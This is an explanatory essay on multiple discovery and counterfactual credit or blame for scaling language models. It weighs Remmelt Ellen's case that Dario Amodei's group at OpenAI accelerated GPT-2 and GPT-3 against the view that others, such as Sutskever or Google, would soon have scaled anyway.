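# Multiple discovery and the credit or blame for AI scaling

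## What the scaling insight was and who is said to be responsible for it

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means training neural networks with more parameters, more data and more computation. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, improved greatly once laboratories began to scale them. Much of the early work took place at the AI laboratory OpenAI under Dario Amodei, who now runs the rival company Anthropic. Several people from that group say they scaled language models to make AI safe. How much credit or blame they deserve depends largely on how different things would be today if Amodei and a few close colleagues had never worked on language models. OpenAI might have trained much the same models a few months later under somebody else, Google might have got there first, or the field might have spent several more years on other methods.

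Histories of the field credit particular people with scaling. A 2025 profile in Big Technology describes Amodei as a visionary, in the eyes of some in Silicon Valley, for pioneering GPT-3, the 2020 language model that led to ChatGPT. Some people who worry about AI accept the same history but blame the group for hurrying a dangerous technology along. The argument continues because members of the group now run one of the leading laboratories. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted his view that staff there understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". Coxon was complaining about present conduct, but anyone who shares his complaint will also want to know who started the race.

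Two terms recur in the dispute. A multiple discovery, or multiple, occurs when two or more people or teams independently make the same discovery, whether or not at the same time. The usual example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each worked out. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person or group. Someone can make a discovery first and still have very little counterfactual impact if a rival would have made it a month later.

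### Networks, loss and power laws

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. The adjustable numbers in that chain are its parameters, which start out random and are tuned by training. A language model is trained on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable, repeating this billions of times.

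The loss is the prediction error that remains, so lower is better. For language models it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token, averaged over text the network has not seen. A network that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. If it always gave one tenth, the loss would be about 2.30.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, estimates it at six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

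In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. In an invented example, a network with 1 million parameters has a loss of 4.00, and every tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 0.8.

| Parameters | Loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.00 | |
| 10 million | 3.20 | 0.80 |
| 100 million | 2.56 | 0.64 |
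| 1 billion | 2.05 | 0.51 |
| 10 billion | 1.64 | 0.41 |

These points fall on a straight line if both axes of the graph are logarithmic, so that each equal step along an axis multiplies the value by the same factor. The gains shrink while the cost of each step grows, which is a reason to stop, but a laboratory can also train a few small, cheap networks and extend the line to estimate how an enormous one should score before paying for it. The real slope is gentle. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95.

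Scaling requires more than adding parameters. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), Amodei compares network size, data and training time to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops if one is increased without the others.

### Regularity, belief, decision, demonstration

"The scaling insight" combines four things: a measured regularity, a belief about how far that regularity extends, a decision to spend heavily based on that belief, and a public demonstration that persuades others. Different people may be responsible for each, and the same person may have been easy to replace in one role but very hard to replace in another.

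The regularity is the finding that loss falls smoothly and predictably, in a straight line on logarithmic axes, as networks, data and compute grow. Because this is a claim about experiments, responsibility for it belongs to whoever ran them and published the fit. Noticing that bigger networks do better is not enough. Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he saw speech-recognition networks improve with size and data at the Chinese search company Baidu from late 2014, but added, "I didn't measure things precisely in those days".

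The belief is that the line will continue and that following it leads to general intelligence. The essayist Gwern Branwen gave this belief its lasting name in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger versions and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. The regularity does not establish this, because the line could bend, or it could continue while better text prediction turned out to have little to do with intelligence.

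Branwen answers the second worry by arguing that the last small reductions in loss require thought. A network gets its first big gains from learning that "e" is common and "z" is rare, and later ones from learning vocabulary and word order. Once its sentences read well, it still makes errors like "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things". Choosing "she" every time, instead of guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character (a bit is another unit of loss), but any human reader would notice the difference. To predict text as well as a person does, a network would have to correctly handle every such case of grammar, memory, physical common sense and motive. Branwen admits to having found this argument unconvincing, rather like a magic trick, before GPT-3. So for years some people had heard the case for the belief without accepting it.

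Amodei did hold this view, though his accounts of when he came to it differ slightly. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says he became convinced sometime between 2014 and 2017, and suggests that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, may have reached it before him. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he mentions his 2017 memo, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it he argued that clever new methods matter much less than a few other things, including raw compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, and the length of training. In the same interview, he recalls that in 2019 he still gave the idea a 50/50 chance of being right. Both memories may be accurate, since giving even odds to an idea that most experts dismissed is a strong opinion. But it is well short of certainty, and OpenAI had to decide whether to spend on odds like these.

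That decision is the third part. Acting on a belief in scaling, unlike merely holding it, means taking machines away from other projects. According to Big Technology, OpenAI gave Amodei 50 to 60 percent of the company's compute for GPT-3, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. By the figures in Brown and colleagues' paper, GPT-3 took nearly ten times the training compute of Google's T5, the next largest model in their comparison, and roughly a hundred times that of OpenAI's own GPT-2. Responsibility for this part extends to whoever controlled the budget and whoever raised the money.

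The last part is the demonstration, which GPT-3 provided. It could translate, do three-digit arithmetic or use a newly defined word after seeing a handful of examples in its input, with no further training, and people had difficulty telling its news articles from human ones. A laboratory that ran the same experiment but kept the results secret would have made the decision without demonstrating anything to others. Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener on why this difference matters. Wiener thought the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could work, because a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it.

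### The people

The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors. One participant in the discussions behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) compared work on that scale to experiments at large particle accelerators, which need many people with different skills. Even so, arguments about credit and blame focus on the same eight people. The roles below come mostly from the contribution statements in the two 2020 OpenAI papers.

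- Dario Amodei trained in physics and biophysics, worked at Baidu and Google, and joined OpenAI in 2016. He "designed and led the research" on GPT-3. In July 2017 he told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*: "I mainly work on safety".
- Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, led the scaling-law measurements with Sam McCandlish. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation that Anthropic recorded among its co-founders, he says that he had got bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends.
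- Sam McCandlish predicted, with Kaplan, that a giant language model would go on improving, and the two used scaling laws to guide GPT-3's size and data. Neither paper gives a personal motive.
- Tom Brown is GPT-3's first author and helped to build the model and its training infrastructure. He was also a co-author of a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, which Amodei presented as safety research.
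- Paul Christiano was the other half of OpenAI's two-person safety team in mid-2017 and wrote widely about the problem of controlling advanced AI. His documented link to scaling is thin: Brown and colleagues thank him for early discussions of it and do not list him as an author.
- Ilya Sutskever, whom Reuters (2026) describes as OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, was an "early advocate" of scaling models of this kind. The reason he gives, in a remark that Branwen quotes, is technical: the ideas already existed, but the field lacked large amounts of data and compute and, beyond those, the "conviction" that putting them all together would work.
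- Alec Radford built GPT-1, the first model in the series, and first showed that language models can pick up a task from a few examples. The account of his work on GPT-3 is purely technical.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief executive, was responsible for the company and its funding. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money for safe and powerful AI.

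Here, a safety-motivated researcher is someone who gave reducing the dangers of advanced AI as a main reason for their work. The term describes people's stated reasons, not their effect. It clearly fits Amodei and Christiano, on evidence from the time. TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) introduced Amodei as OpenAI's team lead for safety research, and he was sought out for *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) as a machine-learning researcher concerned about AI risk. The evidence for Brown is indirect. Kaplan says his reasons were personal. Altman gave safety as one of his reasons, but he did so in court in 2026, while defending himself against a lawsuit that accused him of betraying OpenAI's mission.

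It is harder to show that anyone scaled language models for the sake of safety. In mid-2017, three years before GPT-3, they were not yet the plan. Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI's agenda centred on reinforcement learning across many environments, in which a program learns by trial and error. He did say that OpenAI as an institution thought one had to be at the forefront of AI to work on safety, an early form of the later argument. Asked whether concern about risk might delay a useful technology, he replied that his safety research, if anything, "accelerates progress a little bit", probably as a minor effect.

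The explicit link comes from the founders' later recollections. In the conversation Anthropic recorded, one founder says the scaling work belonged to the safety team, which wanted to forecast AI trends so that others would take both the team and safety seriously. Another says human feedback was "the whole reason" for scaling the models up. In this method, which comes from the 2017 paper, a person picks the better of two short clips of a program's behaviour. The program builds a model of what the person seems to want and trains itself to satisfy that model. The founders hoped to do the same with language models, which would have to absorb a good deal of implicit human knowledge, but the early ones were not capable enough.

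This reason is coherent, and the founders could hardly have made it up afterwards, since the human-feedback paper came out well before GPT-3. But they also run a company founded on the idea that safety and scaling belong together. The introduction to the GPT-3 paper gives different reasons for the work: labelled examples are expensive to collect for every new task, models trained on narrow data pick up spurious patterns, and people don't need thousands of examples to learn a task. Safety was also not the only thing that drew Amodei to AI. Big Technology traces his path there partly to his father's death in 2006 from an illness that became 95 percent curable within four years, which is a reason to want faster progress.

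## The view that a few safety-motivated researchers drove scaling

On one view, language models grew when they did because Dario Amodei and a handful of colleagues at OpenAI, most of them worried about the dangers of AI, insisted on making them bigger. The fullest case for this comes from Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at AI Safety Camp, a training programme. In 2025 Ellen argued that the people who went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic had "acted in effect as moderate accelerationists". Ellen accepts that they cared about safety and tried to delay some releases, but says they still kept choosing the course that sped AI up.

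Much of Ellen's evidence comes from *Empire of AI* (2025), journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI. Ellen had thought of Amodei for years as a safety researcher and was surprised to learn from the book how large a part he played in building the GPT models.

### How OpenAI came to build GPT-2 and GPT-3

According to Hao, GPT-1 drew little attention in 2018 but earned Alec Radford a larger share of OpenAI's computing power. One of Amodei's teams had used human feedback to teach a simulated figure to do backflips, and around this time he was looking for a way to try it beyond toy problems, but GPT-1 was too weak. In 2019 he told Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough "that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". This is better evidence of his motive than the founders' later recollections, because he said it before Anthropic existed.

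Radford and Amodei worked together. Radford gathered a bigger and more varied collection of text, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models, ending with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Another of Amodei's teams was working out the scaling laws.

People disagreed about what GPT-2 showed. *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023) discusses a test in which the model received five English sentences with their French translations, then a sixth sentence in English only. It continued the pattern by producing French, but the translation was terrible, by Amodei's account hardly better than looking up each word in a dictionary. Some people saw only a bad translation program, but Amodei's group saw that it had inferred the task without being trained for it, and they could think of no reason why a larger model would not do it well. Hao writes that many at OpenAI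 who had doubted that language was a route to general intelligence now reconsidered. Amodei began to think it might be the fastest route, while the robotics team kept having trouble with its mechanical hand.

OpenAI needed money for the next step and hoped to get it from Microsoft. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and other executives already favoured an investment, but Bill Gates did not. He was unimpressed by OpenAI's program that played the video game Dota 2 and its robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. He wanted a model that could digest books and answer questions about them. In April 2019 a few researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, which persuaded him just enough for the deal to go ahead. Microsoft invested $1 billion. Ellen notes that OpenAI could spend most of this on discounted time on Microsoft's machines.

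Microsoft was also about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 V100s, then Nvidia's best chips for training neural networks. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once on a single language model. People in the field considered a training run on a few dozen chips large, and many of Amodei's colleagues doubted that the plan would work. Some argued for growing the models step by step, which they thought was more scientific and predictable. Amodei would not give way, and OpenAI soon promoted him to vice-president of research. Big Technology's profile gives a lower figure, 50 to 60 percent of the company's compute, perhaps because it describes what Amodei received and Hao describes what he asked for. On either account, one project took at least half of OpenAI's compute.

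But Amodei did not have the power to do this alone. Hao names three leaders who backed him. Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his own idea that transformers (the network design behind all the GPT models) would improve with size. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to be as ambitious as possible. None of these reasons depends on safety, and none would have disappeared if Amodei had left. According to The Nation's review of the book (2025), Hao treats scaling as a core part of OpenAI's business model and of Altman's agenda as its leader. Ellen draws on the same reporting but gives Amodei the central role.

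### From the history to "at least a few years"

Ellen's argument is spread over a long polemic, but the part about scaling comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Amodei's group led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3.
2. Without the group, OpenAI would have scaled much later or not at all. GPT-2 helped to win Microsoft's investment, and the investment paid for GPT-3.
3. No other organisation would have trained a language model on that scale for at least a few years.
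4. A product like ChatGPT needed a model on that scale.

Therefore the group brought such a product forward by at least a few years.

The first premise is well supported, both by Hao's account and by the scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues, whose ten authors include four future founders of Anthropic: Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Amodei. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) counts seven founders, so more than half worked on this paper. Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project". Hao adds that the results later led the group to leave OpenAI sooner. One of those who left told her that the scaling laws implied ever higher training costs, so anyone who wanted to start a competitor was "on a clock". This evidence shows who did the work, but not what would have happened if they had done something else.

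Ellen also objects to their publishing the paper, since it drew competitors' attention to the idea of scaling faster. Ellen remarks that studying how fast fission reactions scale was scientifically interesting too, and that people who wanted more time for safety work had little reason to show rivals how to make progress. The objection has some force against this group in particular. If they did the scaling work to forecast AI trends, as they say in Anthropic's recording, then anyone who read the published forecast could also learn from it what to build.

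The second premise is weaker, and Ellen words it cautiously. Microsoft "might not" have invested without GPT-2, and it is "not implausible" that OpenAI would have failed, because it was a nonprofit spending heavily on researchers whose projects made no money. Ellen credits a $30 million grant, recommended by the philanthropic adviser Holden Karnofsky, with keeping OpenAI running after Elon Musk, its biggest backer, left. But Gates was the only holdout among the Microsoft executives Hao describes, and the others might have invested without his support.

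Ellen admits that the post-mortem is deliberately one-sided, because Anthropic's staff already make the case for the defence. Ellen also says outright that it gives the false impression that Amodei and other safety people developed GPT by themselves. Sutskever officially directed the scaling of transformers at OpenAI. Radford led the work jointly with Amodei, and Ellen lists him among those who made no public commitment to safety. These concessions are fair, but they weaken the post-mortem's argument more than Ellen acknowledges, because Sutskever and Radford would still have been at OpenAI if Amodei's group had refused to take part.

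The "few years" figure comes from the third premise. Ellen writes that OpenAI's existence shortened the wait for a ChatGPT-like product "by, I guess, at least a few years", but gives no calculation. The guess is about the whole company, so it applies to a few of its employees only if the second premise is also true.

Suppose that without Amodei's group, OpenAI would have built the same model *a* years late and the fastest rival would have built it *b* years late. The group's absence would then have delayed the model by the smaller number, min(*a*, *b*). Ellen's guess concerns *b*. If *b* is three years but Sutskever and Radford would have got the model built after one, the group's effect is one year. The effect is three years only if OpenAI would have taken at least that long without the group, or given up.

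Even *b* is hard to determine, because people who had not worked at one laboratory would have worked at another. Big Technology says that Amodei worked at Google for ten months before joining OpenAI, and that his former Google colleagues then invented the transformer. Without OpenAI, he might still have been at Google when they did.

Ellen relies mostly on Hao for the claim that rivals were years behind. Hao concludes that no other company would have put up the money before seeing ChatGPT. Ellen also writes that no other company was prepared to train transformers on text at this scale. That may be right about GPT-3 itself, though Google had already trained T5 with about a tenth of GPT-3's compute. Whether rivals were years behind depends on how long Google would have taken to scale up the remaining tenfold, and the history of decisions inside OpenAI does not settle that.

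### The same attribution as praise

Amodei's admirers tell much the same story. Anjney Midha, an investor Amodei called when he was starting Anthropic, asks him in one conversation why he was so confident in scaling "when everybody else thought that was crazy talk". Amodei cites GPT-2, and then his surprise that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs. Only about 0.1 to 1 percent of the scraped text was Python, and nobody had made a special effort to collect it. He reasoned that if the model could learn that much from so little, more code and more compute would take it much further.

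"Everybody else" is an exaggeration, because Sutskever, Brockman and Altman all backed the plan. But the founders describe themselves in a similar way. One of them says in Anthropic's recording that much of what passes for mature consensus is herd behaviour. This founder argues that someone who bets against it contributes a great deal even if they are right only half the time, because nobody else is adding the same thing.

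That is a claim to counterfactual impact, and it restates Ellen's third premise in flattering terms. If nobody else was going to make the bet, the founders deserve much of the credit for what followed and much of the blame for the harm, but they deserve less of both if somebody else was about to make it. Praising Amodei as a lone pioneer is therefore inconsistent with excusing him on the ground that scaling was bound to happen.

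Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, told Big Technology that so much of the company's early days felt inevitable "to people on the inside". I doubt that this contradicts the view that a few researchers drove scaling, because he was describing a path to better models that Anthropic's staff could already see. Someone can be sure that a bigger model will work and still think that few others will build it.

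### Why they thought it responsible to go fast

In 2017 Amodei described a fairly cooperative plan. OpenAI was working closely with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Wiblin reports that one aim was to avoid a race to deploy systems before anyone had shown they were safe. Amodei compared safety research to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible whether or not there is ever a fire. Two years later he was arguing for the largest language model OpenAI could build. Ellen lists three reasons people in his circle gave for thinking this was responsible, and rejects them all.

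#### Somebody else would do it

The first argument is that if OpenAI did not scale up GPT, another company soon would. Ellen replies that the likeliest company, Google, held back until ChatGPT forced it to act. Big Technology likewise says that Google "mostly sat on" the transformer.

Ellen also thinks that Amodei's group could have looked at GPT-1, decided that the future was too precious to risk, and found allies to help them stop the work. OpenAI might have pushed them out for it, much as Google, in Ellen's account, pushed out the researcher Timnit Gebru over a paper on the risks of large language models. Ellen believes the world would be better off now if they had tried.

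Perhaps it would, but the example is awkward for Ellen because Google went on to build large language models after Gebru's departure. A protest by Amodei's group would have caused a delay only if OpenAI could not easily do without them, which is the second premise again.

#### The leader can afford to be careful

Hao reports the second argument in the most detail. OpenAI had warned that people might misuse GPT-2, and a larger model would make the danger worse. Amodei told his colleagues that this was no reason to stop. He argued, and Altman agreed, that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible and then hold the result back, so that its lead over less careful competitors would give it time to make the model safe.

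The plan required the people who wanted to hold the model back to control its release, and they did not. OpenAI soon offered GPT-3 as a commercial product. Hao writes that Amodei and others complained to board members about how Altman had handled this and the Microsoft deal. They thought he had let dissenters believe they had a say until it was too late to change anything. Amodei told Big Technology that one does not control release decisions, among other things, "just by training the models". Ellen adds that OpenAI's habit of publishing gave away the lead anyway, since outsiders could build their own versions from the published descriptions. The safety-minded staff did hold back GPT-2's code for about nine months.

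I think Ellen is right on this point. The argument for going first depended on control over releases that Amodei's group did not have, and he has more or less said so.

Ellen also replies that the lead did little for safety, because human feedback mostly improved the models' surface behavior, and any company with customers and regulators to please would have done the same. Amodei, by contrast, told Midha that the best solutions to safety problems "almost always involve AI itself", and that theorists who worked on safety apart from AI development had not got very far. His example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, where strong models can help researchers understand weaker ones. If he is right, some safety work could not have started until somebody had built a capable model. But that would not mean the model had to come as early as 2020, or that OpenAI had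 to build it.

#### Unused hardware makes for a sudden jump

The third argument is about what people at OpenAI called hardware overhang. Computation gets cheaper every year whether or not anyone trains large models with it. If its price halved every two years and every laboratory agreed to wait six years, the same budget would then buy eight times as much computation. The first laboratory to break the agreement could make six years' worth of progress in one leap, and society would have no chance to adapt gradually. On this reasoning, it is safer to use the hardware as it arrives.

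Paul Christiano, Amodei's colleague on the safety team, recalls this as a fairly common motive at OpenAI in the early days. He thinks in hindsight that the effect was real, and he guesses that it mattered more than all the additional safety research that slower progress would have allowed. Altman later argued similarly in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that a short wait followed by a gradual rise in AI's abilities was the safest combination.

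Ellen's best reply is that the supply of hardware depends on the demand for it. Microsoft built more data centres for OpenAI, and Nvidia made more chips for everybody. Suppose, in the same invented example, that the rush to build large models shortens the halving time from two years to eighteen months. After six years a given budget buys sixteen times as much computation instead of eight, so there is more progress over the same period even without a sudden jump. Ellen also points out that anyone who wants to race can use the argument, and that Altman, after using it, sought money from the United Arab Emirates for new chip factories, which would add to the hardware that was supposed to be the problem.

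Which effect is larger depends on how much cheaper AI chips would have become without the boom in language models. One defender of the laboratories conceded to Ellen that the boom had sped up progress in these chips, but still preferred an early, gradual rise because it gives researchers longer to study each generation of models. Ellen admitted not knowing how to model the question soundly. Christiano's estimate is a guess too, and he was judging a strategy that he and his friends had followed.

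### Replies to Ellen

An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 answered that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong. The employee said that Hao had not been a reliable source on Anthropic in their experience, and that the case was too one-sided and uncharitable to deserve much more than strong disagreement. They mentioned having much non-public information but gave no details. The reply may well be a reason to doubt Ellen's later chapters, which accuse Anthropic of breaking commitments and lobbying against regulation, but not the account of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because OpenAI made the decisions about those models before the employee joined Anthropic.

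Ellen thinks safety-minded donors were wrong to fund a competitor to OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, one of Anthropic's first investors, replied that the founders would have had no trouble raising the same sum from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. But he admitted that investing had signalled approval, and that this had given him pause.

Other readers accepted the history but disputed the blame. One thought it "definitely fair" to say that Anthropic's leaders had brought advanced AI closer by a significant amount. But this reader argued that if everyone who worries about AI refused to work on it, the main result would be to leave people who do not worry in charge, and the delay would be small by comparison. Ellen does not think having worried people involved has made enough difference to justify speeding up AI.

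Belief that AI could become very powerful may explain why people who feared it were so prominent in building it. Clark told Big Technology that Amodei looked at the technology and "assumed it would work", and that anyone who assumes this will start to worry about safety. A founder similarly says in Anthropic's recording that to care about safety, you first have to believe that AI could become very powerful. In the 2010s, most researchers did not believe this or thought it unwise to say so. The few who did were therefore unusually likely both to worry about AI and to bet on it.

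This supports Ellen's third premise, because it suggests that few other people were ready to take the same gamble. It also makes the safety motive less important than the name of this view implies. If the researchers pushed for scaling mainly because they believed in it, somebody who shared that belief could have done the same without any thought of safety. Sutskever was already at OpenAI, already believed in scaling, and gave technical reasons for it.

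## The view that scaling would have come anyway

Sutskever and others outside Amodei's safety teams also expected bigger networks to work. The opposing view is that so many people had heard the idea, and computing was getting cheaper so steadily, that somebody would soon have trained a model like GPT-3. On this view, removing any one person from the history would change little except some names and dates.

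Hardly anyone disputes that somebody would eventually have scaled up AI models, but people disagree about how long it would have taken. A list of early believers in scaling is of limited help in settling this, because they believed rather different things.

### Early believers

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reasoned from the price of computing. Looking back thirty years later in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) says he noticed in the early 1970s that his mainframe was far too slow even for simple stereo vision. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec recalls that in 1974 he imagined wiring together a million of Intel's new one-chip computers, for a few billion dollars, and using the growing machine to evolve the algorithms.

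His published forecast is firmer evidence. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) starts from the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated its work at 100 trillion instructions a second. Extending the trend in prices, he expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. He attributed AI's slow start to the speed of researchers' computers, which stayed at about a million instructions a second between 1960 and 1990. The price of a typical machine fell from millions of dollars to thousands over that period, but the field bought more machines instead of faster ones.

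Moravec expected large computers "at the factory" to do the training and pass the results to many smaller machines, which is roughly how companies now build and sell models. But he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human being, so AI would have to wait for cheaper machines. OpenAI spent a comparable sum on GPT-3 anyway. Moravec's trend line explains why such a model was becoming affordable, but not why anyone built it in 2020 instead of waiting for the price to fall another tenfold.

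Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, also extrapolated from hardware. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) expected the fastest supercomputers to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020. He thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, with an average estimate of 2028. He wrote that computer power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms, for which he looked for clues in neuroscience. More computing would help with the search and let the algorithms be less efficient. People sometimes count Legg's forecast as an early statement of the scaling hypothesis, but this is a much weaker claim than saying that simple, existing methods are nearly enough.

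In the comments, Legg added that most of the researchers he knew who worked on general AI didn't mention it in their papers because they feared colleagues would call them cranks. So there were probably more believers than the published record shows. Their fear also suggests that they would have had a hard time asking an employer for a supercomputer.

Sutskever came much closer to the later idea. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions* describes talks that he and Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, gave while Sutskever worked at Google. Both were confident that a large ten-layer network could match a person at any perception task that takes a person a tenth of a second. A neuron fires only about ten times in that period, so the brain must do the task in about ten sequential steps.

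In August 2015 Ilya Sutskever told Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that anyone who trains a very large, deep network on a lot of data "will almost necessarily succeed", and that everybody knew this by then. He later recalled, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, that he realised this himself in 2010 or 2011, after his colleague James Martens trained a ten-layer network from end to end. The 2015 interview also traces his realisation to Martens' work, so the recollection is well supported.

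But in 2015 Sutskever, one of the most confident advocates of large networks at Google, was still missing a piece of the idea behind GPT. He was talking about supervised learning, in which somebody labels each example with the right answer, while the GPT models learn mostly from unlabelled text. He called learning without labels "mysterious". He couldn't say exactly what researchers wanted from it, and he knew of no important application in which it made a profound difference.

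Rich Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, gave the general principle a famous statement in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation win by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He complains that most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed. According to *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's notes on the essay, its examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Language models are not among them, although OpenAI had announced GPT-2 a month earlier. Matuschak also notes that Sutton thought the field had not fully absorbed the lesson, partly because researchers find it more satisfying to build in their own understanding of a problem. If Sutton was right, the principle was well known in 2019 but still unpopular.

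Amodei gives this view some support. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that Sutskever "might've been the first one" and that a few people reached similar views around the same time, mentioning Sutton and Branwen. That is generous, since Amodei has a good claim to priority. But he says he was convinced by 2017, whereas Sutton's essay came out in 2019 and Branwen's followed GPT-3. Evidence from the time shows only Sutskever holding the view that early, and he worked with Amodei at OpenAI during the years that mattered most.

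### Scaling without belief

Companies may not have needed to believe the scaling hypothesis to build enormous models. One participant in a forum discussion argued this in August 2020, three months after the GPT-3 paper. Bigger models did better, and a company that could make money from them would not need a theory of intelligence to justify spending less than $5 million. Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters almost as an afterthought. Microsoft had trained one with 17 billion, and the participant suspected it was mainly to test some software.

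On this account, OpenAI's conviction let it scale up in one large jump, where others would have done so gradually, one paper at a time. The participant guessed that this made a difference of a handful of years at best. The guess predates ChatGPT, so hindsight about the boom did not shape it. It is surprisingly close to Ellen's guess of at least a few years, though the two might agree on three years and still disagree about whether that is a long time.

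### A world without the people who worried

One alternative history of AI removes far more people. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began warning about advanced AI long before most researchers took it seriously, never speaks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom or to the future heads of DeepMind and OpenAI, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

Google, Microsoft and several Chinese laboratories do most of the work instead. Researchers still invent the transformer, because machine translation needs it, but nobody talks about general intelligence or making models ever larger. By 2021 cloud companies are selling models somewhat better than GPT-2 as dull office infrastructure. Hobbyists discover that much larger models are much better but can't afford to keep scaling, and the big companies quietly take up the idea. Models reach the training compute of GPT-3.5 in 2025 and the size of GPT-4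 in 2026, both about three years later than in reality.

In the story, chips keep improving while scaling is delayed, so a model the size of GPT-4 eventually costs a few million dollars to train instead of a hundred million. In 2027 companies put billions into training and deploy the results internally at once. By 2028 this world has almost caught up with AI 2027, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, but with little safety research and hardly anyone watching. The author admits that the story isn't evidence. It illustrates the argument that without the founders who worried about AI, scaling would have started later and then gone faster, with less attention to the danger. If that is right, the people who started scaling early also made it more gradual, and they deserve less blame and some credit.

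One commenter thought the delay would have been shorter. Their leading guess was that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement, different people and companies would lead AI, and the field would be perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025. Thinking machines were already a standard topic in philosophy courses and science fiction, Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, and Moravec was publishing forecasts. Yudkowsky did help founders meet funders, but the commenter compared this to a catalyst speeding up a reaction that would have happened anyway.

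The author replied that this was the habit of treating technology as predetermined, and questioned whether Microsoft and Facebook, given their goals and incentives, would have concentrated on language models. The author added that solar power was also accessible, but companies dropped it for a couple of decades when the excitement and the market went away.

The solar example is a good counterexample to the view that a technology arrives as soon as it is possible. But in the author's own account, somebody still notices that scaling works, and most of the lost time is made up within seven years. The two views differ mainly on how big the gap was in the middle.

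The rapid catch-up also depends on an assumption unrelated to Yudkowsky. In the story, ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines, licenses its technology to several other firms during the pandemic. Chipmakers can therefore expand quickly when demand comes. Without those licences, late starters would have found chips scarcer and more expensive, especially if Ellen is right that the AI boom itself has driven chip production.

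### Christiano's few days

The most careful estimates concern a safety technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rather than scaling itself. RLHF trains a program on people's choices between its outputs, and Amodei's group wanted to bring it to language models.

Paul Christiano helped invent RLHF at OpenAI, and critics say it sped up dangerous AI by making chatbots profitable. Christiano (2023) defends the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He guesses, "wildly" by his own description, that his part in RLHF and early language models sped up the field by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. He thinks he may have brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

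He has several reasons for such a low figure. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, and each extra person working on a problem adds less than the last. Other companies would have adopted RLHF once they needed it. Until then, they could have trained models to imitate good answers, which he thinks works nearly as well. He thinks ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good the models had become.

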